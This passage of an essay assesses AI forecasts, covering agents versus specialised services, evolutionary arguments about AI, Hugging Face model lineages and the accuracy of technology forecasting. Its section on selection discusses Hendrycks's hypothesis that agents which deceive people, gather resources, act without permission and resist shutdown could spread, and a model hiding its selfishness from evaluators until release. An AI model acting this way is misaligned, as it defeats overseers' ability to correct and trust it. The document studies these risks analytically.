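4. Developers will then be able to produce a service for almost any task. The whole collection is generally intelligent, even if no single program in it is.

The services could include agents with limited jobs, but Drexler doubted the value of a single agent that keeps rewriting itself. His example of a safe service is translation. A translator may need deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but it takes in a text, returns a text and stops. Separating development from use also helps developers. A carmaker can pool data from millions of miles of driving a day, train one system centrally and test it before sending it to every car.

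He partly agreed with Gwern about competition. In markets and on battlefields, the need for fast reactions can justify giving AI control of tactics. In strategy, speed matters less, mistakes do more harm, and people have time to weigh advice. Amdahl's law supports the distinction. If a board takes a week to make a decision that takes a year to carry out, removing the board saves about 2% of the total time.

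In his talk, he called the model "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive", which makes it hard to score as a forecast. If companies build a single general agent anyway, a supporter can say that they ignored good advice.

### The products of 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that clicks and types in a web browser. A month later Anthropic released Claude Code, which edits files, runs tests and corrects its own mistakes. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the companion site to a book about the dangers of AI, gives much the same explanation as Gwern, that laboratories build agents because it makes business sense and users want them.

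Gwern's economic forecast therefore did well. In 2016 most commercial AI classified, translated or recommended things, so it would have been wrong to predict that the leading kind of AI would stay dominant. But the forecast gave no date or measure of success, and people still pay for AI that gives advice, such as chat assistants, which answer many questions and leave the user to act.

The forecast about intelligence was less accurate. Today's agents got most of their knowledge by predicting a fixed collection of text, without choosing anything, and the reinforcement learning that came later depends on that passive stage. But reinforcement learning has improved recent models so much that some critics go too far when they conclude that agency is a thin layer on top of a large predictive model.

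Drexler correctly predicted that AI would take over research piece by piece and that companies would combine models into larger systems, but he wrongly expected those models to be specialised. In 2023 he acknowledged that one language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions, and that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought. He still considered his overall model a good fit, partly because developers can easily adapt a general AI model to a narrow role.

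Agents made of several cooperating models give some support to both Drexler's forecast and Gwern's. In a system Anthropic described in June 2025, a lead agent plans a piece of research, assigns parts of it to other agents that work in parallel, and combines their findings. Anthropic reported that the system scored 90% higher than a single agent on an internal test, but used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. The division of work resembles Drexler's coordinated services, although the workers are general models with different instructions. As Gwern expected, the user hands over a whole job and doesn't approve each step.

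People have kept more control over direction than over individual steps, which favours Drexler's forecast. At Google DeepMind, for example, people still steer or contribute to most code changes. But agents there also control part of the computing budget, so they may be starting to make some strategic decisions as well as tactical ones.

### Whether AI models meet the conditions for natural selection

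Companies can reward a design without anything like biological evolution taking place. The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for natural selection, and none of them mentions genes. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems will meet all three:

- **Variation.** Individuals must differ. AI models differ in their data, training and instructions.
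- **Inheritance.** New individuals must resemble earlier ones. A fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights, and even a model trained from scratch reuses earlier architectures and data.
- **Differences in reproduction.** Some variants must leave more successors than others because of their traits. Developers copy and adapt some models far more than others.

Reproduction among published models can be uneven. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces the descendants of IBM's Granite 3.1 on the platform Hugging Face. Granite 3.1 had 18 direct descendants, only two of which had descendants of their own. Such counts don't show whether the successful models had better traits or just better publicity.

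Meeting the conditions also doesn't determine which traits will spread. The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the general mathematics of selection, separates two causes of change:

change in the average trait = Cov(w, z) ÷ w̄ + E(w × Δz) ÷ w̄

Here z is the amount of a trait in a model, w is the model's number of successors, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance Cov(w, z) is positive if models with more of the trait tend to have more successors. Δz is the average change in the trait from a model to its successors, and E means the average over all models.

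Suppose half of all agents act without permission (z = 1) and half ask first (z = 0). Each independent agent has three successors and each cautious one has one. Selection adds 0.25 to the average z, so the independent share rises from 50% to 75%. Now suppose developers retrain a third of the independent agents' successors to ask permission. That subtracts 0.25, so the share stays at 50%. Selection still favours independence as strongly, but the retraining cancels its effect.

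### The case for selfish systems

Hendrycks expects selection to win this contest. If one company tells its AI agent never to break the law and a rival tells its agent not to get caught, the rival's agent can do everything the first can and more. It will sometimes earn more as a result, and other companies will copy it. Companies that check every decision will fall behind those that don't. Over many generations, which can be far shorter for AIs than for humans, agents that deceive people, gather resources and resist being switched off could spread even if nobody wanted them.

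He calls behaviour selfish if it spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. An AI that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless can count, and so can one that makes its users dependent on it. Under this definition, part of the forecast comes true whenever a successful product harms somebody, but this doesn't show that successful systems will seek power, which would be more dangerous.

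Hendrycks answers the objection that people choose which AI systems to build by arguing that competition constrains their choices. A manager who picks the more profitable model over the safer one is responding to market pressure, so Hendrycks sees little point in separating artificial from natural selection. He adds that people may be unable to withdraw a system once they depend on it, much as nobody could now shut down the internet and rebuild it securely. He treats the strength of selection as uncertain and says it depends on how fast AI systems adapt, how varied they are and how hard their developers compete.

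### Domestication

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs meet the conditions too, but people bred many of them to be gentle and obedient, often by killing aggressive animals or preventing them from breeding. Wild animals tend to be selfish because selfishness helps them leave offspring. But when a breeder controls reproduction, how many offspring an animal leaves depends on what the breeder wants.

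By this standard today's AI models are domesticated, because people decide which ones to train and release. Boudry and Friederich stress that domesticated doesn't mean safe, since people have bred dogs to fight and an army could develop AI to kill.

They use aviation to show that competition can make a technology safer. Passengers avoid airlines they consider dangerous, and the 1988 Lockerbie bombing, which exposed security failures at Pan Am, contributed to the company's bankruptcy. Hendrycks uses aviation to argue for regulation, noting that deaths in American commercial aviation fell by 95% over 20 years under an agency that approves every design. Both explanations are plausible. But buyers have less reason to avoid an AI agent that cheats third parties, because the cheating may go unnoticed and the agent's owner may profit from it, whereas an air crash is highly visible and kills the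 airline's own customers.

Another problem is that breeders can select only for traits they notice. Boudry and Friederich compare opaque neural networks to crops before modern genetics, when breeders could choose useful plants without knowing how inheritance worked. They mention that some potato varieties turned out to be poisonous, which also supports Hendrycks's argument, because the breeders had not been selecting for poison.

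A model that understood how developers were judging it might hide its selfishness until after release. Boudry and Friederich answer that such a model would already have to be selfish, so selection wouldn't explain where the selfishness came from. In a Darwinian explanation, the trait would have to grow over many generations without developers noticing and correcting it. This is a good reply to Hendrycks's argument, but it doesn't cover the possibility that a single training run produces a deceptive model, which Boudry and Friederich set aside as a different kind of risk.

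Both sides agree that selection could favour aggression and self-preservation if AI systems began copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing power and money. Boudry and Friederich say such systems would have "gone feral". Until that happens, domestication is the better description of how models reproduce, though it leaves open how far competition dictates what the breeders choose.

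### Family trees of 1.86 million models

Hugging Face has a large record of how models inherit traits. Laufer and colleagues collected data on 1.86 million models from the site and linked each derived model to the parent its developers named. The ten largest families grew along S-shaped curves, like those of logistic substitution.

The team treated each model's metadata, a short text listing details such as its task, languages and licence, as its DNA. They counted the terms in each text, gave more weight to rare terms, and compared the resulting lists of numbers. Models in the same family were much more alike than random pairs. Surprisingly, two models fine-tuned from the same parent usually resembled each other more than either resembled the parent.

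Random mutation would produce the opposite. Suppose each child independently changes a trait with probability m, and every change leads to the same new value. A child matches its parent with probability 1 − m, while two siblings match with probability

(1 − m)² + m²

If m is 20%, these are 80% and 68%, so a child is closer to its parent. If m is 60%, they are 40% and 52%, so siblings are closer to each other. So siblings can be more alike than parent and child only if changes are very common and tend in the same direction, or if the changes cluster in particular families.

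Some of the effect may come from the labels, because a fine-tuned model's metadata normally includes a tag naming its parent, which its siblings share but the parent lacks. The pattern also appeared in model cards, the longer descriptions that developers publish, but software generates some of these from templates that siblings could share.

Several traits drifted in a consistent direction:

- **Licences** changed in 15% of parent–child pairs, mostly from restrictive or commercial terms to more open ones. Google's Gemma licence requires developers to pass its terms on, yet many descendants carry licences without them. Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure for openness outweighs fear of enforcement, though carelessness could explain some cases.
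- **Tasks** changed in 23% of pairs, and 95% of the changes fitted a single ordering, from basic jobs such as extracting features toward classification and reinforcement learning.
- **Languages** narrowed from many to a few, usually including English.
- **Documentation** shrank by about half from parent to child.

These changes, which people make when they produce a successor, are values of Δz in the Price equation. The study did not measure whether a permissive licence or a shorter description gives a model more descendants, so it is evidence of directed change, not of selection. It also covers only labels and descriptions, so it can't show whether models are becoming more deceptive or more obedient.

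The records are also incomplete, because developers don't always name a model's parent. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) addresses the related problem of inferring which models descended from which, but it assumes that every intermediate model is present and that each model has only one parent. Real families can break both assumptions. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026), which uses the same Hugging Face data, counts merging as one way to make a new model, and a merged model has two or more parents.

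### A predicted split into species

Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence*, predict that different environments will favour different AI systems, much as isolated populations can become separate species. They score a system's fitness by adding four qualities, each rated from 0 to 1:

fitness = a × capability + b × trust + c × affordability + d × compliance with local rules

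The weights add up to 1 and vary with the buyer. In their example, a regulated European bank might give trust a weight of 0.35 and local compliance 0.30, while a Silicon Valley start-up might give capability 0.45 and affordability 0.30. They conclude that groups of small, specialised models can beat a large general one in most institutions.

The forecast of a split depends heavily on Baciak and colleagues' assumption that trust falls as models grow, because larger models are harder to audit. They also assume that trust shrinks with each setting in which a model operates. If the chance of a damaging incident is 0.1% in each of 1,000 settings, trust falls to 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. By that reasoning, people should hardly trust any widely used product, including airliners. Baciak and colleagues leave "full empirical calibration" of the weights and rates to future work, so for now their mathematics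 shows only what would follow if the assumptions were true.

Buyers with different needs can also share the same base model. A bank, for example, can run an open model on its own computers and fine-tune it for its own rules. The narrowing of languages on Hugging Face fits this pattern, in which specialised models descend from a general one. The pattern is closer to Drexler's later view than to the idea of separate species.

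### Foresight, borrowing and changing rules

Computers copy files almost perfectly, so most variation in AI is deliberate. This lets developers support a design that is worse today because they expect it to be better later, which natural selection can't do. Investors are funding alternatives to the transformer on this basis. A forecaster who looks only at current success will miss such designs, although the developers' expectations may also be wrong.

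Companies can copy their rivals, whereas animals inherit mostly from their parents. Hendrycks gives the example of Microsoft, which built its Edge browser on the same technology as Google's Chrome after Chrome had defeated Internet Explorer. In AI, OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a competitive one four months later. A method can therefore dominate a field even if the company that invented it does not. Boudry and Friederich add that frequent borrowing makes AI development less like standard Darwinian evolution, because the lines of descent become tangled.

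Buyers and governments can also change what counts as fit. Nuclear power became one of the safest sources per unit of energy, although some early critics had expected competition to produce cheap, unsafe reactors. Some analysts think the rules became so strict that they held back its growth. Regulation can therefore make a technology safer while reducing its share of the market. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate, because general AI can fail in many more ways than a reactor, whose few failure modes are well understood.

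The same kind of rule could reverse the advantage in Hendrycks's example of the agent told not to get caught. Suppose an illegal act earns the agent's owner $1 million if nobody notices, and the authorities detect one act in ten. The expected gain before any penalty is $900,000, so the act is profitable unless the penalty exceeds $9 million. If the authorities detect one act in two, a penalty just over $1 million is enough to make it unprofitable. A forecast that selfish agents will win therefore depends on assumptions about how often people will catch them and how much their owners will lose when they do.

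## What the nine cases show about the limits of forecasting

Like the forecast about selfish agents, most of the others have a step where the evidence runs out and the forecaster has to guess what developers, buyers or officials will do. These are the nine cases, with their outcomes as of December 2026:

| Case | Evidence | Prediction | Level | Outcome so far | Step that held or failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
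| Paper counts (2019) | Words, citations and a list of past leaders | Hao: deep learning would lose its lead. Eger's team: leading topics would stay ahead | Architecture and training recipe | Hao wrong so far. Eger's team right on text generation, wrong on adversarial networks | Big topics stayed big, but counts gave no warning of newcomers |
| Trained programs (2021–2026) | Thousands of past papers and experiments | Which concepts researchers will combine, and which of two ideas will do better | Any | Good at the first task, moderate at the second | Popularity persisted, but comparing pairs is much easier than picking one winner from many |
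| Bitter lesson (2019) | Four past contests | General methods that use more compute will win | Any | Right about language models | The rule excluded hand-written knowledge but could not rank methods that learn |
| Transformer wager (2022) | How long earlier architectures lasted | Frankle: transformers will still lead in January 2027 | Architecture | Very likely right, if hybrids count | Investment protected the leader, but the terms left "Transformer-like" undefined |
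| Evolution anchor (2020) | Computation in animal brains | Transformative AI in the early 2050s | None named | The date now looks too late | The upper limit still stands, but methods improved much faster than Cotra assumed |
| Learning algorithm (2019, 2021) | How evolution produced brains that learn | Clune: automated search would design it. Byrnes: people would | Training recipe | Mixed | People kept most of the design work, but AI systems took over much of the programming |
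| Brain organisation (2015, 2019) | Rewired brains and the small genome | Cannell: general learners would win. Zador: AI would need more built-in structure | Architecture and training recipe | Cannell mostly right, Zador mostly wrong | Developers used more data in place of inborn structure |
| End of text pretraining (2024, 2025) | Limited text, brain sizes and animal learning | Sutskever: other sources of progress would take over. Sutton: learning from experience would overtake language models | Training recipe | Sutskever right for over a year, until pretraining recovered. Sutton undecided | The argument about text gave the right direction, and the brain graph added little |
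| Market selection (2011–2026) | What buyers reward | Gwern: agents would displace tools. Drexler: AI would be a set of specialised services. Hendrycks: selfish systems would spread | System design | Agents spread, but general models run most services. Hendrycks undecided | Owners did want to save labour, but had less need for specialised models |

Predictions about broad families of methods did better than predictions about particular designs. Large networks that learn from data remained dominant, as Cannell expected. Adversarial networks lost their lead, and so did the recurrent networks that LeCun, Bengio and Hinton had backed for language in 2015. But broad predictions are of little use to someone who has to choose one design.

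Biology rarely settled a disagreement. Cannell and Zador both started from how little information a genome can hold, but reached opposite conclusions. Sutton and Karpathy agreed that animals hardly ever learn from correct answers, but disagreed about whether machines should start by learning from them. Both disputes depended on engineering questions, such as how much data developers could collect, that more facts about animals would not have answered.

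Arguments about costs and incentives have a somewhat better record, though there are only a few. Gwern's economic argument for agents and Rush's reasons for expecting to lose his own bet have both held up so far. But Drexler also reasoned from how companies develop products, and he was wrong about specialisation.

### How earlier technology forecasts turned out

Reviews of older forecasts report success rates from 14% to 76%, largely because they define success differently. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested whether nine attributes of a forecast affect its accuracy. Only the forecasting method and the number of years the forecast looked ahead had a statistically significant effect. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones. However, the events that experts predicted were the most likely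 to happen eventually, so experts seem better at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods better at predicting when.

That review counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted year. A ten-year forecast made in 2000 therefore had to come true between 2007 and 2013, and a twenty-year forecast between 2014 and 2026. Distant forecasts did much worse even though they had a wider window.

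In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) used an easier standard. They collected 81 predictions about ground warfare in 2020 from five sources from the 1990s, including a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior army scientists each scored the predictions they felt qualified to judge, from 0 for false to 1 for entirely true. A prediction counted as entirely true if the technology existed anywhere in the world as a fully tested prototype, a product on sale or a system in experimental use.

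A third review, *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), looked back at 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in 1967. These are the results of all three, some of them as Kott and Perconti summarise them:

| Forecasts | Standard | Success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Various technologies, up to 10 years ahead | Close to the predicted year | 38–39% |
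| Various technologies, 11 or more years ahead | Close to the predicted year | 14% |
| 100 innovations, 1967 to 2000 | A panel judged the forecast good and timely | Under 50% overall, about 80% for computers and communication |
| 81 military technologies, 1990s to 2020 | The technology exists | 76% overall, 87% for information technology, 65% for physical technology |

Predicting which method will dominate is harder than predicting which methods will exist. Someone who predicted in 2016 that language models without full attention would exist by 2026 would have passed the military test easily, without saying whether such models would lead. *Futurism's Track Record*, a forum post based on wide reading rather than a systematic survey, similarly rates past futurists as fairly good at judging what is technically feasible and poor at judging which working prototypes will become popular products.

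The better results for computing are also less encouraging for forecasting AI methods than they look. The 2002 review suggests that forecasters did well on computers because computers were already getting steadily more capable and cheaper in 1967. Those trends help predict a computer's power, but not its design.

A success rate also leaves out developments that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti call this a profound limitation of their study, since failing to foresee an enemy's weapon can be as serious as expecting one that never arrives. In AI, forecasters would have missed both the transformer and the diffusion model in this way.

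Scores for individual futurists are also hard to interpret because there is no clear benchmark for a good one, as *the track record of futurists seems fine* acknowledges. It counts about half of Isaac Asimov's predictions and about 35% of Robert Heinlein's as correct. *futurist predictions*, a harsher assessment, gives the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. It also covers John Naisbitt, who looked for trends in newspapers much as Hao looked for them in abstracts. Naisbitt's predictions were too vague to score, although his general picture was probably more accurate than most.

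Open Philanthropy, which employed Cotra, makes grants whose results may take decades to appear, so it had a practical reason to want better evidence about long-range forecasting. Its *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* concludes that we can learn very little from past forecasting exercises. Few forecasters stated how confident they were, and reviewers could seldom compare the results with a simple baseline. One forecast from 1964 was that a central data store "with wide access" would appear between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which it came true depends on whether wide access means thousands of people or billions. The foundation also paid the team behind the 2013 review for a follow-up on long-range forecasts, and found those results hard to learn from too.

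### How errors grow with time

Trend extrapolation is easier to check, because a researcher can hide the data after any past year and try to forecast it. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) did this more than 6,000 times, forecasting the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors and beer, up to 20 years ahead.

They assumed that the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a steady trend plus a random shock, and that the shocks never wear off. The average squared error of a forecast is then

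K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

where τ is the number of years ahead, m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend, and K is the typical size of a yearly shock. The term τ comes from new shocks, which add up over time. The term τ²/m comes from getting the trend itself slightly wrong, an error that grows every year the forecaster extends the line. The fraction allows for uncertainty about K, and matters only when m is small.

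Taking the square root gives the typical error, here in multiples of K:

| Years ahead | 5 past changes | 10 past changes | 33 past changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 8.8 | 5.9 |

Real squared errors were about twice as large as this formula predicts, because a good year tends to follow another good year. Farmer and Lafond corrected for this and applied the result to solar panels. Prices had fallen by about 10% a year, with K = 0.15 and m = 33, and stood at 82 cents per watt in 2013. For 2030, 17 years later, the calculation goes like this:

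- The trend lowers the logarithm of the price by 17 × 0.10 = 1.7, which gives a middle forecast of about 15 cents.
- The typical error, with the correction, is about 1.03. That corresponds to a factor of 2.8 in either direction.
- The 95% range therefore runs from about 2 cents to $1.13.
- The chance that panels cost at least as much as in 2013 is about 5%. Without the correction it would be only 1 or 2%.

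The same method gives the chance that one technology will overtake another. Suppose a rival costs a third as much as solar panels and its price has no trend. The trend lines cross after 11 years, when the logarithm of solar's price has fallen by ln 3, or about 1.1. If the rival's price fluctuates as much as solar's, solar has an 18% chance of being cheaper after five years, 50% after 11 and only 71% after 20. A forecaster who knows both trends quite well can therefore remain unsure which technology will be cheaper long after the expected crossing.

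AI is probably harder to extrapolate than solar panels, because technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. K was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the natural log of the yearly improvement factor. In Alexander's figures, the efficiency of AI methods tripled every year from 2020 to 2025, which would imply a K of about 0.85. Extending that trend for another five years predicts a 243-fold gain, with a typical error of a factor of 46 either way. This is only a rough guide, since none of the 53 technologies improved that fast. Even the cost of DNA sequencing fell only about 2.3-fold a year.

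These results may also make trend extrapolation look more reliable than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power, which a forecaster in 1960 would not have known to leave out.

Many analysts prefer experience curves, which relate cost to the total amount produced so far, over trend lines that relate cost to the date. According to *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), the two methods usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts, so agreement between them is weak evidence that either is right.

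### A steady curve with a changing leader

Even an accurate forecast of performance may reveal nothing about the method behind it. Suppose method A doubles its score every year until it stalls at 32, and method B starts far behind but quadruples its score every year:

| Year | Method A | Method B | Best score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 32 | 16 | 32 |
| 6 | 32 | 64 | 64 |

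The best score doubles every year. A forecaster who extended that trend from year 5 would predict the year 6 score exactly, but would have no reason to suspect that A was about to lose.

Kott (2019), in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, concludes that "disruptions are what keeps the trajectory of technology stable." He gives the example of how many calculations per second $1,000 could buy, which rose fairly smoothly as mechanical calculators gave way to vacuum tubes and then to transistors. He also measured how much energy weapons can direct at a target, per second and per unit of weight, from bowmen in 1300 to tanks in 2015. That figure doubled about every 60 years until the 1830s and about every 15 years after that. Each weapon improved slowly, then quickly, then levelled off, by which time another was overtaking it.

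When the leading method slows down, researchers have more to gain from trying something else, and customers who expect regular improvement will pay for whatever provides it. Much the same happened in 2025, when OpenAI's gains from pretraining paused and the next gains came from reinforcement learning.

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) explains how the inventor Ray Kurzweil turned the pattern into a general law, in which a "cascade of S-curves" adds up to endless exponential growth. But nothing guarantees that a successor technology will arrive in time. For example, airliners fly no faster today than in the 1960s. Fisher and Severini also cite the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 extrapolated from the doubling of coal extraction. He later predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

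Smooth historical curves are also easier to draw in hindsight. Kott had to join two straight lines, and nobody in 1800 could have known that the slope was about to quadruple.

### How long the current leader might last

A forecaster with no idea what will replace deep learning can still estimate how long it will stay in front. Hao's list has five changes of leading method in about 60 years, or one every 12 years. If a change is equally likely at any time, the chance of going t years without one is

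e^(−t/12)

For ten years that is e^(−0.83), or 43%.

Five events are too few to make this figure reliable. The 95% interval for the underlying rate runs from one change every 37 years to one every five years, so the chance of ten more years without a change could be anywhere from 14% to 76%.

Another approach ignores past changes and uses only the leader's age. Suppose we are looking at a random moment in the leader's time at the top, so that the fraction already over is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the leader has been in front for T years, it will last at least t more whenever that fraction is no greater than T/(T + t). The probability of this is also

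T/(T + t)

Deep learning has led for 14 years, counting from the ImageNet contest of 2012, so its chance of leading for ten more is 14/24, or 58%. Transformers have led language research for about eight years, since BERT in 2018, so their chance of leading for ten more is 8/18, or 44%.

| What the forecaster counts | Numbers used | Chance of ten more years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changes on Hao's list | 5 in 60 years | 43% |
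| The same list, with symbolic and knowledge-based methods as one period | 4 in 60 years | 51% |
| Changes on the list by Jensen and colleagues | 3 in 69 years | 65% |
| Age of deep learning's lead | 14 years | 58% |
| Age of the transformer's lead | 8 years | 44% |

The first four rows all describe deep learning, yet their answers differ by up to 22 percentage points. Some of them also conflict with the last row. Hao's list gives deep learning a 43% chance of leading in 2036, while the age rule gives transformers 44%. Both calculations are reasonable, but transformers are a kind of deep learning, so they can't have a better chance of leading than deep learning as a whole.

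The right reference class depends on the question being asked, so more arithmetic won't identify it. A student choosing a field mostly needs a forecast about deep learning, while a company designing a chip around attention needs one about the transformer.

The historical rate used in both calculations also leaves out two recent changes. No earlier leading method had its own chips and hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, which should make deep learning harder to replace. But AI agents at Google DeepMind now run their own experiments for the next Gemini model, so researchers may test candidate designs much faster than in any period on Hao's list, which could make a replacement easier to find. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

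The age rule is also weak because it assumes that forecasts are made at random moments, while people tend to ask whether a method will last just when rivals start to look promising. Frankle and Rush made their bet a year after the first strong state-space models appeared, and by then the transformer's remaining period of dominance may have been shorter than its age alone would suggest.

### Nine cases but few independent tests

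One event largely decided eight of the nine outcomes, so together they provide less evidence than nine independent cases would. Transformers trained on huge amounts of text turned out to be far more capable than most people expected. That success supported Sutton's rule, Cannell's general learner and Frankle's side of the bet, and it weakened Hao's article and Zador's call for more built-in structure. It also made Cotra's date look too late. If large language models had stalled in 2020, most of these verdicts would be different. Only the programs that predict links and experimental results have had many separate tests.

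The forecasts also share some evidence. Hao, Sutton and Clune all relied partly on the success of neural networks in computer vision. Human intelligence evolved only once, and every forecast that compares AI with people draws on that single case.

People also tend to remember forecasts that were strikingly right or wrong. Hardly anyone still discusses the many predictions from 2015 that some forgotten architecture would dominate, so it is hard to say how often such predictions fail. Sutton's four contests have the same problem on a smaller scale, since he chose them after they were over.

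Several forecasts were worded too vaguely to be judged clearly right or wrong. A forecaster who writes "Transformer-like", "pretraining as we know it" or "in the long run" could claim success after quite different outcomes. Even a precise forecast can be impossible to check when companies publish little about what they build.

Finally, forecasts can change the outcomes they predict. Chip makers that expect transformers to last design chips for them, which helps transformers last. Fisher and Severini describe a similar effect among companies and countries, where the belief that AI will transform society creates pressure to develop it first.

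This effect could also distort the military results. By a looser measure, Kott and Perconti counted 89% of the predictions as successful because they pointed to areas where research had advanced and people were still investing. But one of the five sources was a US Army planning project, which may have guided some of that investment. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025) now recommends that NATO use such forecasts to manage research. If NATO does, its forecasts may score well partly because it funded the research they predicted.

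### A test for comparisons with evolution

Comparisons with evolution usually go wrong when someone copies a feature of animals without asking why animals have it. Three questions can catch many of these mistakes:

1. What exactly does the argument carry over from nature to AI?
2. What caused that feature in nature?
3. Is the same cause present in AI?

Here is how several earlier examples come out:

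| Feature in nature | Probable cause | Is the cause present in AI? | Result in AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cells in the visual cortex that each respond to a small part of the scene | Nearby points usually belong together, and objects can appear anywhere | Yes, because cameras record the same world | Convolutional networks led computer vision for years |
| Brain cells that communicate in spikes | Spikes carry signals reliably along thin fibres | No, because chips can pass exact numbers | No advantage by 2019 |
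| Compact rules for wiring a brain | The genome is too small to list every connection | No, because developers can copy every weight | Developers reuse whole trained models |
| Separate modules | Connections use material and energy | Between machines, but mostly not inside a chip | Large models are only partly modular |
| Selfish behaviour | No breeder controls which animals reproduce | Mostly not, while developers decide which models to copy | Undecided |
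| Steeper growth of brain size in hominids | Disputed | Unknown | No clear basis for a forecast |

The test seems to work well on these examples, but the right cause is much easier to name once the outcome is known. The test could also lead us to reject a good idea. If the cause that produced a feature in nature is missing in AI, the comparison gives no reason to expect that feature, but engineers may want it for a different reason. For example, developers adopted mixture-of-experts models mainly to save computation, not wiring.

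Continual learning is a fairer test of forecasting because nobody yet knows the outcome. Mammals probably have to keep learning throughout their lives, because an animal can't know in advance where it will find food or which neighbours are dangerous, and no other animal can copy that knowledge into its brain. AI is only partly in that position, because a developer can pool the experience of millions of users in one new model. But an agent working at a company also has to learn things that are not in any training data, such as which supplier always delivers late. The comparison supports a forecast that successful agents will need some lasting memory of their own, but not that they will need to store it in their weights, because notes in a file might be enough.
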